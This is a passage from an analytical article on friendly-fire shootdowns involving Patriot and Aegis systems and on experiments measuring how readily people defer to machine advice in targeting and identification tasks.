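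Missing communications help to explain the loss of the Tornado, but not this shootdown. The batteries and the command post were in contact, and the mistake spread through that contact. The published findings include little about the F/A-18's transponder. If the computer was showing a ghost track, there was no aircraft at the displayed position to answer an IFF query, so even a working transponder might not have prevented the launch.

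According to Hawley, the Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. Central Command later told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign. Hawley points out that such a rule is often impractical against ballistic missiles because there may be no time to ask. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he explains that the Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement.

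### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could be alert at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Over the following months Hawley's team read inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched Patriot crews train.

The team's explanation begins years before the war, with what it called "undisciplined automation". Designers automate whatever they can, and users adopt the result, without enough thought for how it will affect the operators. The operators are left with whatever the computer cannot handle. Patriot's developers had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them or how the Army should train people for them. Operational tests had shown that the computer misclassified tracks,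 but software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it.

The second part of the explanation is that the crews misused the automation, by which Hawley means that they relied on it when this wasn't warranted. He again puts much of the responsibility on the Army, which taught set drills, placed inexperienced soldiers in key positions and moved people on before they became proficient. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills officers needed to track aircraft. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with someone at the controls.

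Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in Iraq. Because he wrote it 11 years earlier, the paper is harder to dismiss as hindsight than an explanation written after an accident. Still, the recollection is Hawley's own, and general warnings about automation fit many kinds of accident.

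Test results and the British findings on training support the first part of his diagnosis. The evidence for the second part is weaker, because Hawley's published accounts do not establish which information each operator examined and ignored before firing. The team inferred automation bias from the Army's training, the unit culture and the outcome. Vane had also complained of "absolute trust in automation" when he commissioned the work, so the team began with that explanation in mind. The crews probably trusted the computer too much, but the published evidence does not show how much that trust contributed to each death.

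### Software, procurement and missing data links

Ding argues that studies of military accidents start too late, after a weapon has reached its users. He blames a "waterfall" method of procurement, in which developers set the requirements at the start, build the system and test it with soldiers only near the end, when major changes are expensive. Hawley told an interviewer that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. He said the Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

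Known faults could go unfixed for years. Tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Training exercises had also shown that the encrypted IFF mode performed badly, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had arranged a thorough fix. The board also found that people wrongly assumed that Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft routinely shared and matched their tracks, and wrote that a Patriot battery could in fact be "very much alone".

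Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have greatly reduced the risk, because they would still have had little time or information for overruling the computer. He relies heavily on Hawley's research, and both trace the accidents to early design decisions. They differ most over the value of expert crews, which Hawley emphasizes more, while Ding wants soldiers involved in designing the software from the start.

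The Tornado case favours Ding's argument. Tighter classification criteria or a working transponder would probably have prevented the launch, and a data link might have. A more sceptical crew would have had to wait while an apparent missile approached, with nothing on the screen to suggest it was an aircraft.

The F/A-18 case gives more support to Hawley. Better software might have removed the false track, but a director who understood the automatic mode could also have kept the launchers on standby. More data links might only have spread the false report faster. Crews who knew that neighbouring radars could produce the same ghost track would have had reason to doubt the second report.

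*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) offers a way to combine the two explanations. It applies the engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model to the Tornado case. In this model, a system can be unsafe even if every component works as specified, and operator error is a product of the conditions in which people work. The Patriot computer followed its criteria and the crew followed its rules, but together these allowed the crew to fire at a friendly aircraft in self-defence, so asking whether the human or the machine failed would miss the problem.

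### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis because the two systems are similarly automated but the services came to control them differently. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the computer's output, while the Navy put more emphasis on the judgment of the ship's commander and crew. Even when an Aegis ship fires automatically, it follows a doctrine that the commander has chosen.

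The comparison suggests that the available settings do not determine how much control people exercise, but it cannot isolate the effect of habit. An Aegis ship has a staffed combat information centre, while a Patriot battery had two people in a van and sometimes a poor radio connection. The weapons also face different threats in different surroundings. A habit of relying on human judgment does not guarantee a better decision either, since the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misread correct data about an airliner in 1988.

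Procurement does not explain the contrast either. Ding finds that the Navy developed Aegis by the same waterfall method, with limited feedback from sailors and unrealistic tests. So both services received systems with serious weaknesses.

The Army later added a fire coordination centre, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser, to the Patriot battalion's command post. It considered moving the decision to fire there from the two-person van. In a 2006 test of the new centre and extensive software changes, Hawley's team still saw frequent simulated fratricides, along with lost network connections and wrongly matched tracks. The soldiers had completed their scheduled training for the test but had not met the training's performance goals.

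## Shootdowns that fit the explanation only in part: USS Vincennes, the Red Sea and Kuwait

The Patriot crews of 2003 fired at tracks that a computer had mislabelled. Writers on military automation cite three other shootdowns, in which the computer's role was different or is still unknown. A crew can believe a wrong output, reject a correct one or misread an ambiguous one. Telling operators to trust their screens less would help prevent the first error but could make the second more likely.

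### USS Vincennes: the last seven minutes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, reconstructed those minutes from testimony, logs and the Aegis system's data tapes. The tapes differed so much from the crew's memories that he called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist.

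| Time (UTC) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes | In the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor announces a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells its headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
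| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 ft | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Soon afterwards, an operator starts reporting a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |

The F-14 label came from a misread IFF signal. IFF equipment replies in several modes. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The airliner sent only a Mode III code throughout its flight, but the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

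When an operator selected an aircraft to query, the equipment listened for replies from the aircraft's position at that moment, and it kept listening there until the operator moved the zone by hand. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still listening to the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply.

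The supervisor's indicator did not link a reply to a particular track. The main Aegis system did, and it had recorded only the airliner's Mode III code for this track. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again after the announcement and received only Mode III, but he was still convinced it was an F-14. By then a colleague had typed "F-14" beside the track on the large display.

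A few people had doubts. The supervisor himself had looked for the aircraft in the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, two operators judged it to be a pilgrim flight, and their captain decided that it was no threat. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

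### The belief that the airliner was descending

The altitude reports that reached Captain Rogers were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting over the ship's internal circuit that it was descending, although his own console showed a steady climb. By the end he was shouting. Three others supported him, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they may not have reached this conclusion independently. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

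The four large screens used by Captain Rogers and his senior officers showed each track's position, course and label, but not its real-time altitude, which someone had to read as a number on a smaller console display. Rogers had his screen set to the gunboats and usually left the console readings to his operators. His air-warfare adviser had a console in front of him. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his review that a quick look at it would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser passed on the report of a descent without checking it. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them".

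The tapes do not record what the captain and the adviser had called up on their displays, so that part of the account depends on testimony, some of which was unreliable. One supervisor remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet before the missiles hit. Fogarty matched this figure to a reading taken 33 seconds after the hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. The ship's report later that day still gave 7,800 feet and descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how the Pentagon repeated the error in its first public account, in which Crowe announced that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor.

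The medical team suggested that the false reports came from "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have called out only the distance, which listeners mistook for altitude, or might have swapped the two numbers when reading his console. The coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which favours a mix-up of this kind because it is exactly the rate that results from hearing "eleven, ten, nine" miles as thousands of feet.

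A third explanation involves the airliner's track number. The Vincennes first shared the track with other ships as 4474, but the number later changed to 4131. In *Machine Failing*, Ding cites a reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy captain, in which Aegis automatically replaced the original number with the one the Sides had entered, and 4474 became attached to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who then asked about 4474 would have received data on an aircraft that really was descending.

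Fogarty found that no second aircraft had carried the number 4131 and concluded that the tracks had not been confused. That finding does not rule out Dotterway's account, which concerns the old number, 4474. His own timeline includes an operator who called up 4474 at 06:52 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots, although the tapes showed about 380. The match is suggestive, but the operator had that aircraft on screen for only five seconds, and it was then at 11,900 feet, higher than the airliner, so it could not have produced a reading of 7,800.

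### Three readings of the Vincennes

The best evidence for automation bias is the crew's acceptance of the F-14 label. Crist wrote that the label became a "positive, authoritative identification" once it was in the system, but a person had entered it. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, so the crew could not have deferred to Aegis on that point. The one misleading machine output was the Mode II reply. The supervisor had to interpret it, and he attached it to the wrong aircraft. His colleagues then trusted his announcement.

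Kahn and colleagues read the case the opposite way, writing that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. Press coverage in 1988 also blamed the crew rather than the computer, as in Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. The inquiry supports only part of this reading. Aegis held the correct altitude and IFF code, but neither identified the aircraft as civilian. Iranian military aircraft had also used Mode III and at times followed commercial routes. The adviser did not look at the altitude on his console, so he could not have rejected it, and algorithm aversion is not quite the right term.

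Still, closer attention to the machine could have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computer had been his only source of tactical information. The two reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a rapid descent mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have settled the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the crew would have had to treat it as hostile even without the F-14 label. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crist's view fits the sequence of events better, since Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles on an aircraft he believed was an F-14. But Rogers was also running out of time to defend the ship, and that alone might have changed his mind.

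Ding blames information overload and awkward displays more than scenario fulfillment. He reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe lost the argument, so operators had to work this out during combat by comparing readings taken at different times. Ding also argues that Aegis should have alerted the crew when it changed a track's number, and he complains that the official report never mentions RCA.

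The inquiry nevertheless conceded much of his case. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a mode that would make the IFF listening zone follow the selected aircraft. Crowe added that the screens might show "ascending" or "descending". These changes address the two mistakes that did most to make the airliner look like an attacker. They might not have worked, because the captain was watching the gunboats and could have missed the indicator. Even so, the design explanation fits the record best. The crew misread an ambiguous IFF signal and then failed to check a correct altitude, and the equipment made both mistakes easier.

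### USS Gettysburg and the Red Sea shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been launching drones and cruise missiles at the American ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Gettysburg targeted a third jet but did not fire.

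The Gettysburg also had Aegis, but the systems that should have marked the jets as friendly had been failing for weeks. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, describes repeated faults in the ship's IFF equipment and in Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and had restored full coverage only shortly before the shooting.

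Operators changed shift while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new shift did not know about the IFF fault and saw the jets on their screens as unknown contacts. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

The label "unknown" was not false, but it could easily mislead the crew. Almost every friendly aircraft answers a query from working IFF equipment, so silence is normally a good reason for suspicion. But if the ship's own equipment is broken, friendly aircraft appear silent too, and the crew cannot use silence to tell them from enemies. Nobody had told the new shift about the fault, so they could not allow for it.

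The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, which is close to automation complacency. But the problem began with a poor handover, and the published accounts do not show that the operators neglected any check that would have revealed the fault.

Those accounts also do not explain how the jets went from "unknown" to "cruise missile", and none attributes the missile label to Aegis software. The investigators held the captain responsible and judged the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that people across the carrier's strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. If so, contrary evidence was available. But the Navy redacted many of the conclusions,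 and the press accounts do not establish what evidence was on the captain's screen.

The Navy's explanation is mostly about people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. It does not mention deference to a machine. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had no part in planning that night's attack on the Houthis. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, the strike group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire.

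Known software faults contributed to the incident by depriving the crew of information that the jets were friendly. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and another said that correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident had cost more than $55 million, TWZ reports. But the published findings do not show that the computer recommended the attack, so the record does not support calling this deference to a machine.

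### The F-15s lost over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, early in the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first official statement, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase that suggests a missile battery on the ground.

Later reports suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down the American jets. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which a US official said that one F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at them. According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, the pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones entering Kuwaiti airspace. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and Central Command had not publicly confirmed them when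 they appeared. They do not necessarily contradict its first statement, since a country's air defences include fighters.

Some commentary linked the incident to automation before anyone had established the cause. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) mentions the report about the F/A-18 but claims the "general consensus" blames a Patriot missile. The article cites no source for that consensus and no evidence that AI or automatic identification misled anyone. It also concedes that the cause may never be known. Suspecting a Patriot was understandable after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but the reports attributing the shootdown to a Kuwaiti pilot are more specific and, at present, more credible.

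If a pilot did fire, a person chose to attack, but the equipment may still have played a part. The cockpit display may have shown the F-15s as hostile or unidentified, or it may have shown them correctly and the pilot overlooked it. The pilot may also have fired without querying them. The public reports do not show which of these happened, so they are not evidence of either automation bias or algorithm aversion.

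On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz, where Iranian forces had been launching drones and missiles. Central Command's preliminary finding is that another American aircraft wrongly targeted the F-16 (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It is unclear whether a weapon hit the jet, and Central Command has not explained what led to the mistake.

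## The experiment in which people reversed decisions to kill on random advice

Accident records seldom show whether an operator first made a correct judgment and then abandoned it for the machine's, but an experiment can record the judgment before and after the advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, using simulated drone strikes and a robot that gave random advice. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification of the target more than half the time.

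Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, had previously studied human decision-making and culture. According to UC Merced's *How I AI*, he came to the subject through research briefings funded by the US Air Force, where he heard of plans for drone swarms with a human operator "in the loop". As a psychologist, he found this "frightening".

### Twelve simulated drone missions

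Participants controlled an imaginary armed drone that visited 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, so the whole series took about five seconds. Four photographs carried a checkmark, which stood for enemies, and four carried a tilde, which stood for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. Each trial continued in the same way:

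1. The participant identified the target as enemy or ally and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The robot gave its own identification. It disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, regardless of who was right.
3. The participant identified the target again and gave a new confidence rating.
4. The robot commented on the second answer, and the participant chose to fire a missile or withdraw.

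The robot falsely told participants that it was programmed to process such images. It also said that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. During the task, participants never learned whether an answer was right. Beforehand, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. The researchers also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians simply by never firing.

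Holbrook and colleagues preregistered both experiments, recording their plans and predictions in advance. The first tested 135 undergraduates in a laboratory. About half sat near a life-sized humanoid robot, and the others saw the same robot projected on a screen. The second recruited 423 American adults online and assigned each of them one of three virtual robots: the humanoid, a camera-equipped machine that talked in the same way, or the same machine giving its verdicts in a text box.

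| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Force decisions reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A force decision counted as "reversed" if it contradicted the participant's first identification, such as a decision to fire at a target they had initially called an ally. The robot spoke again just before this decision, which gave it another chance to influence the participant. One of its lines was "Wait—you're disengaging when we both agree they are enemies?"

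UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's announcement of the results, reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, but those figures cover only the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, hardly anyone changed an answer, so accuracy across all the trials of Experiment 1 fell from 72% to roughly 63%, which is still a substantial loss from random advice.

Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying allies than after identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist a machine's bad advice to attack more than its bad advice to hold fire. That would give civilians some protection, but the overall reversal rates combine both kinds of advice, and civilians whom an operator first judged to be enemies would not be protected.

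### Human likeness, confidence and perceived intelligence

The robot's appearance made little difference. In Experiment 1, the physical robot was no more influential than its projection. In Experiment 2, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when the humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when the talking machine did and 65.1% when the text box did. The small advantage over the text box seems to come from conversation rather than a human shape, since the talking machine was at least as persuasive as the humanoid.

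The text box result also suggests that politeness was not the main reason people gave way. The talking robots thanked participants who changed their minds and repeated their disagreement to those who did not. The text box put much less social pressure on people and was nearly as influential.

Holbrook and colleagues think people changed their answers mainly because they believed the robot was competent. Participants rated its intelligence at about 4 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings reversed their decisions more often. But they gave these ratings after the task, so someone who had followed the robot's advice several times may have rated it as intelligent partly to justify having done so.

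In Experiment 1, people who reversed their decisions had also started out less confident, averaging 48.9 before the robot's advice, compared with 66.0 for those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed. Their confidence was about the same after reversing, at 48.4, so they seem to have accepted the robot's answer while still doubting it.

When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, even though random agreement carries no information. In roughly 28% of those trials, the participant's answer was wrong. The reversal rate doesn't capture this effect because the answer stays the same. In real targeting, an operator who feels surer might stop looking for further evidence. The Patriot crews similarly grew more certain when a second battery reported the same false missile.

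### How selective the reversals were

People can reverse most of their answers without following the robot blindly. Because there were only two possible answers, the published figures are enough to estimate how often people abandoned correct judgments and how often they abandoned wrong ones.

The robot in Experiment 1 disagreed without regard to accuracy, so it is reasonable to assume that initial accuracy was also 72.1% on the trials where it disagreed. Out of 1,000 such trials, people would then have started with 721 correct answers and 279 wrong ones. They reversed 583 answers and ended with 538 correct, a net loss of 183, so 383 reversals must have gone from right to wrong and 200 from wrong to right.

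| First answer | Trials | Reversed | Rate of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 721 | 383 | 53% |
| Wrong | 279 | 200 | 72% |

People therefore gave up about half of their correct judgments but nearly three-quarters of their wrong ones. These estimates depend little on the initial accuracy assumed for these trials. Any value between 70% and 74% gives a reversal rate of about 53% for correct judgments and between 70% and 73% for wrong ones. If people had reversed the same number of answers at random, about 46% would have been correct afterwards, rather than 53.8%.

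This selectivity came from the participants, since the robot's advice contained no clue to the right answer. They were probably more willing to switch when their memory was weak, which was also when they were more likely to be wrong. By the test for rubber-stamping, their review did filter out some errors. Including the trials where the robot agreed with them, they rejected about 34% of its wrong identifications and 9% of its right ones. But the robot was wrong half the time, so they still accepted far too many of its errors and would have done better to ignore its advice.

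*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested people on a different task. Among participants without prior experience of AI who saw text explanations, 73.3% switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong and 76.7% when it was right, a gap of 3.4 points. For those with experience, the rates were 36.9% and 51.1%, a gap of 14.2 points. The gap in Holbrook's first experiment was larger, at 19 points, even though his participants received no explanations.

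For Experiment 2, the same arithmetic implies that people reversed 70% of their correct judgments and 62% of their wrong ones, which would be worse than reversing at random. Yet in the paper's statistical model, people were less likely to reverse when they had been correct. Both can be true only if initial accuracy on the disagreement trials was above about 75%, ten points higher than the average for all trials. Chance is unlikely to produce such a gap across some 2,500 trials. The dataset is public, so a direct count could resolve the conflict. Until then, the estimate from Experiment 1 is more dependable.

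### When switching is reasonable

Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour "overtrust". The term is accurate given the robot's actual reliability, because random advice deserves no weight. But the participants did not know the advice was random, so following it may have been reasonable given what they knew.

Suppose a person has a probability *p* of being right on a particular trial, the robot has a probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds that it is the robot rather than the person are *q*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *q*). These odds favor the robot whenever *q* is greater than *p*. If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, a person should therefore switch whenever they think the robot is more likely than they are to be right on that trial. Someone who gives themselves a 60% chance of being right and the robot 80%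 should expect the robot to be right in about 73% of their disagreements.

On average, participants in Experiment 2 did believe the robot was better at the task than they were. They rated its ability at 3.78 and their own at 2.85 on a scale from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"). Given that belief, it made sense to switch, especially on trials where their memory was weak. It is harder to say whether they had good reason to believe it.

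The participants had some reason to trust the robot. Remembering a symbol that appeared for two-thirds of a second is hard for a person but should be easy for a machine with a camera. The robot in the laboratory had also been programmed to agree with each participant on the practice trial. Its warning that it was fallible did little to help them judge its advice, because even a machine that is right 95% of the time is fallible.

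Holbrook and colleagues reply that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half of the time. This would have been hard to infer. A robot that is right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who is right 72% of the time on about four trials in 12, and with a person who is right 55% of the time on between five and six. Participants who doubted their memory therefore had little reason to find six disagreements suspicious, and they did not reach the sixth until late in the task.

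Still, nobody had given the participants evidence that the robot was accurate. Most rated it above themselves because of its introduction, its appearance and their general expectations of machines, which are a poor basis for a decision to kill. The experiment best supports the charge of overtrust by showing that people assumed a competence the robot had never demonstrated. Their switching mostly followed from that assumption.

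Other research suggests that the assumption is only part of the explanation. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a family healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory, found that participants tended to side with the robot and suppose that the person had misremembered. But many were likely to follow the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference, which is harder to defend because they had a specific reason to doubt the robot.

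Holbrook's task also forced people to choose between firing and withdrawing. They could not answer "I don't know" or ask to see the photographs again. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could always decline to answer difficult questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to that advice nearly eliminated the "I don't know" answers. Participants with the advice were right about a third as often as those without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it. Adding an "unsure" button to a targeting screen might therefore achieve less than its designers hope.

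### The distance from real targeting

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military methods of identifying targets. It tested memory for an arbitrary symbol, whereas an analyst has to interpret what people and vehicles are doing, often with time to seek more evidence. The participants were civilians without relevant expertise, and the researchers acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful. They call for studies with military, police and emergency medical personnel.

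The experiment also gave no participant advice from a human partner, so it cannot show that people defer more to machines than to other people. No participant worked with an accurate robot either, which leaves open whether they would have relied on a good adviser more than on a random one. The 58% and 67% reversal rates are therefore poor predictions of what a drone crew would do. They do show that people can abandon a correct judgment even when they commit to an answer before hearing the machine's and are told that it can err.

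Whether people accept a machine's advice may also depend on the kind of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethics, participants frequently doubted that a robot could understand morality. People who rely on a machine to identify what a photograph contained may be less willing to rely on it to judge whether an attack is right.

### Robots that had already made mistakes

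Later work from Holbrook's laboratory moved from drone strikes to evacuations. It tests the defence that participants had no evidence against the robot, though it does not replicate the targeting task. 홍 (2026) reports in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* that about 300 students entered a virtual copy of a real laboratory. A guide robot took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. A fire or a shooting then began, and the robot told the students to follow it. 59% followed it past an available safe exit or hiding place towards the danger.

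These students had already seen the robot fail at the same task, finding the way, so their trust is much harder to excuse than the drone participants'. Human likeness also had a far larger effect here, with 69% following a humanoid robot and 49% a non-humanoid one. When the robot lost power instead, every student fled or hid, which suggests they took the emergency seriously. But they knew no real fire could hurt them, and some may have followed the robot because they thought the experiment required it.

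An earlier experiment in a physical building had a similar result. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a mock fire in which people followed a guide robot that had already proved unreliable, even though the researchers had told some of them it had broken down.

Holbrook recommends "healthy skepticism about AI", but general warnings may not produce useful scepticism. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports an experiment in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and deliberately lowered its quality during the task. Urging participants to be sceptical tended to worsen their performance. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025), which draws on the same research programme as the drone experiments, proposes that the machine help by estimating how much its user overtrusts it and responding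 accordingly.

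## Whether soldiers defer as much as civilians

Holbrook's participants were civilians, and people who train for war might defer more or less than they did. An officer who is short of time may rely on a tool the army has tested and issued, while one who has practised identifying targets may trust their own judgment more. Much of the evidence comes from officer cadets rather than people who already approve attacks.

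### Nine thousand adults and an unidentified aircraft

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn ran a preregistered experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Four were European (Britain, France, Sweden and Russia), three were Asian (China, Japan and South Korea), and the other two were the United States and Australia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed them three features to check: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they went through ten test rounds:

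1. The participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.
2. An adviser, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gave its own identification. The description stated either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still under way.
3. The participant kept or changed the first answer.

The adviser was right about half the time, regardless of how well tested it was said to be. About one round in nine had no adviser, and the first answer was final.

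Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched answers, whether to a right answer or a wrong one. People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. This rate is not directly comparable with Holbrook's 58% and 67%, which cover only the trials in which the robot disagreed. Horowitz and Kahn's advice was randomly right or wrong, so it contradicted half of all first answers, and people gave way in at most 46% of disagreements. The true rate may be well below that, because some people change an answer whatever the advice. Participants without an adviser had no chance to change their answers, so the experiment has no baseline for such changes.

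Participants also found the task very hard. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by adopting an adviser's answer, so much of the switching was probably reasonable.

The experiment's main finding concerns people's background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity (how much people had heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and use of AI applications). These are the predicted rates of switching after advice from the algorithm:

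| | Lowest background | Peak | Highest background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. On this reading, people with no background avoid the algorithm, people with a little rely on it too much, and people with a lot rely on it about as much as they should. But a switching rate can't show that 16% is the right amount and 25% too much, because both include good switches and bad ones. The high-knowledge end of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

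An additional analysis supports the interpretation better because it separates switches that corrected a mistake from switches that made a right answer wrong. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. So knowing more about AI may help people choose when to switch, at least if they are unsure of themselves.

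Unlike Holbrook's design, this one included a human adviser. People switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. People in this task therefore deferred to humans as well as machines, although they seem to have trusted an algorithm still in testing more than an analyst at the same stage.

### Cadets at West Point

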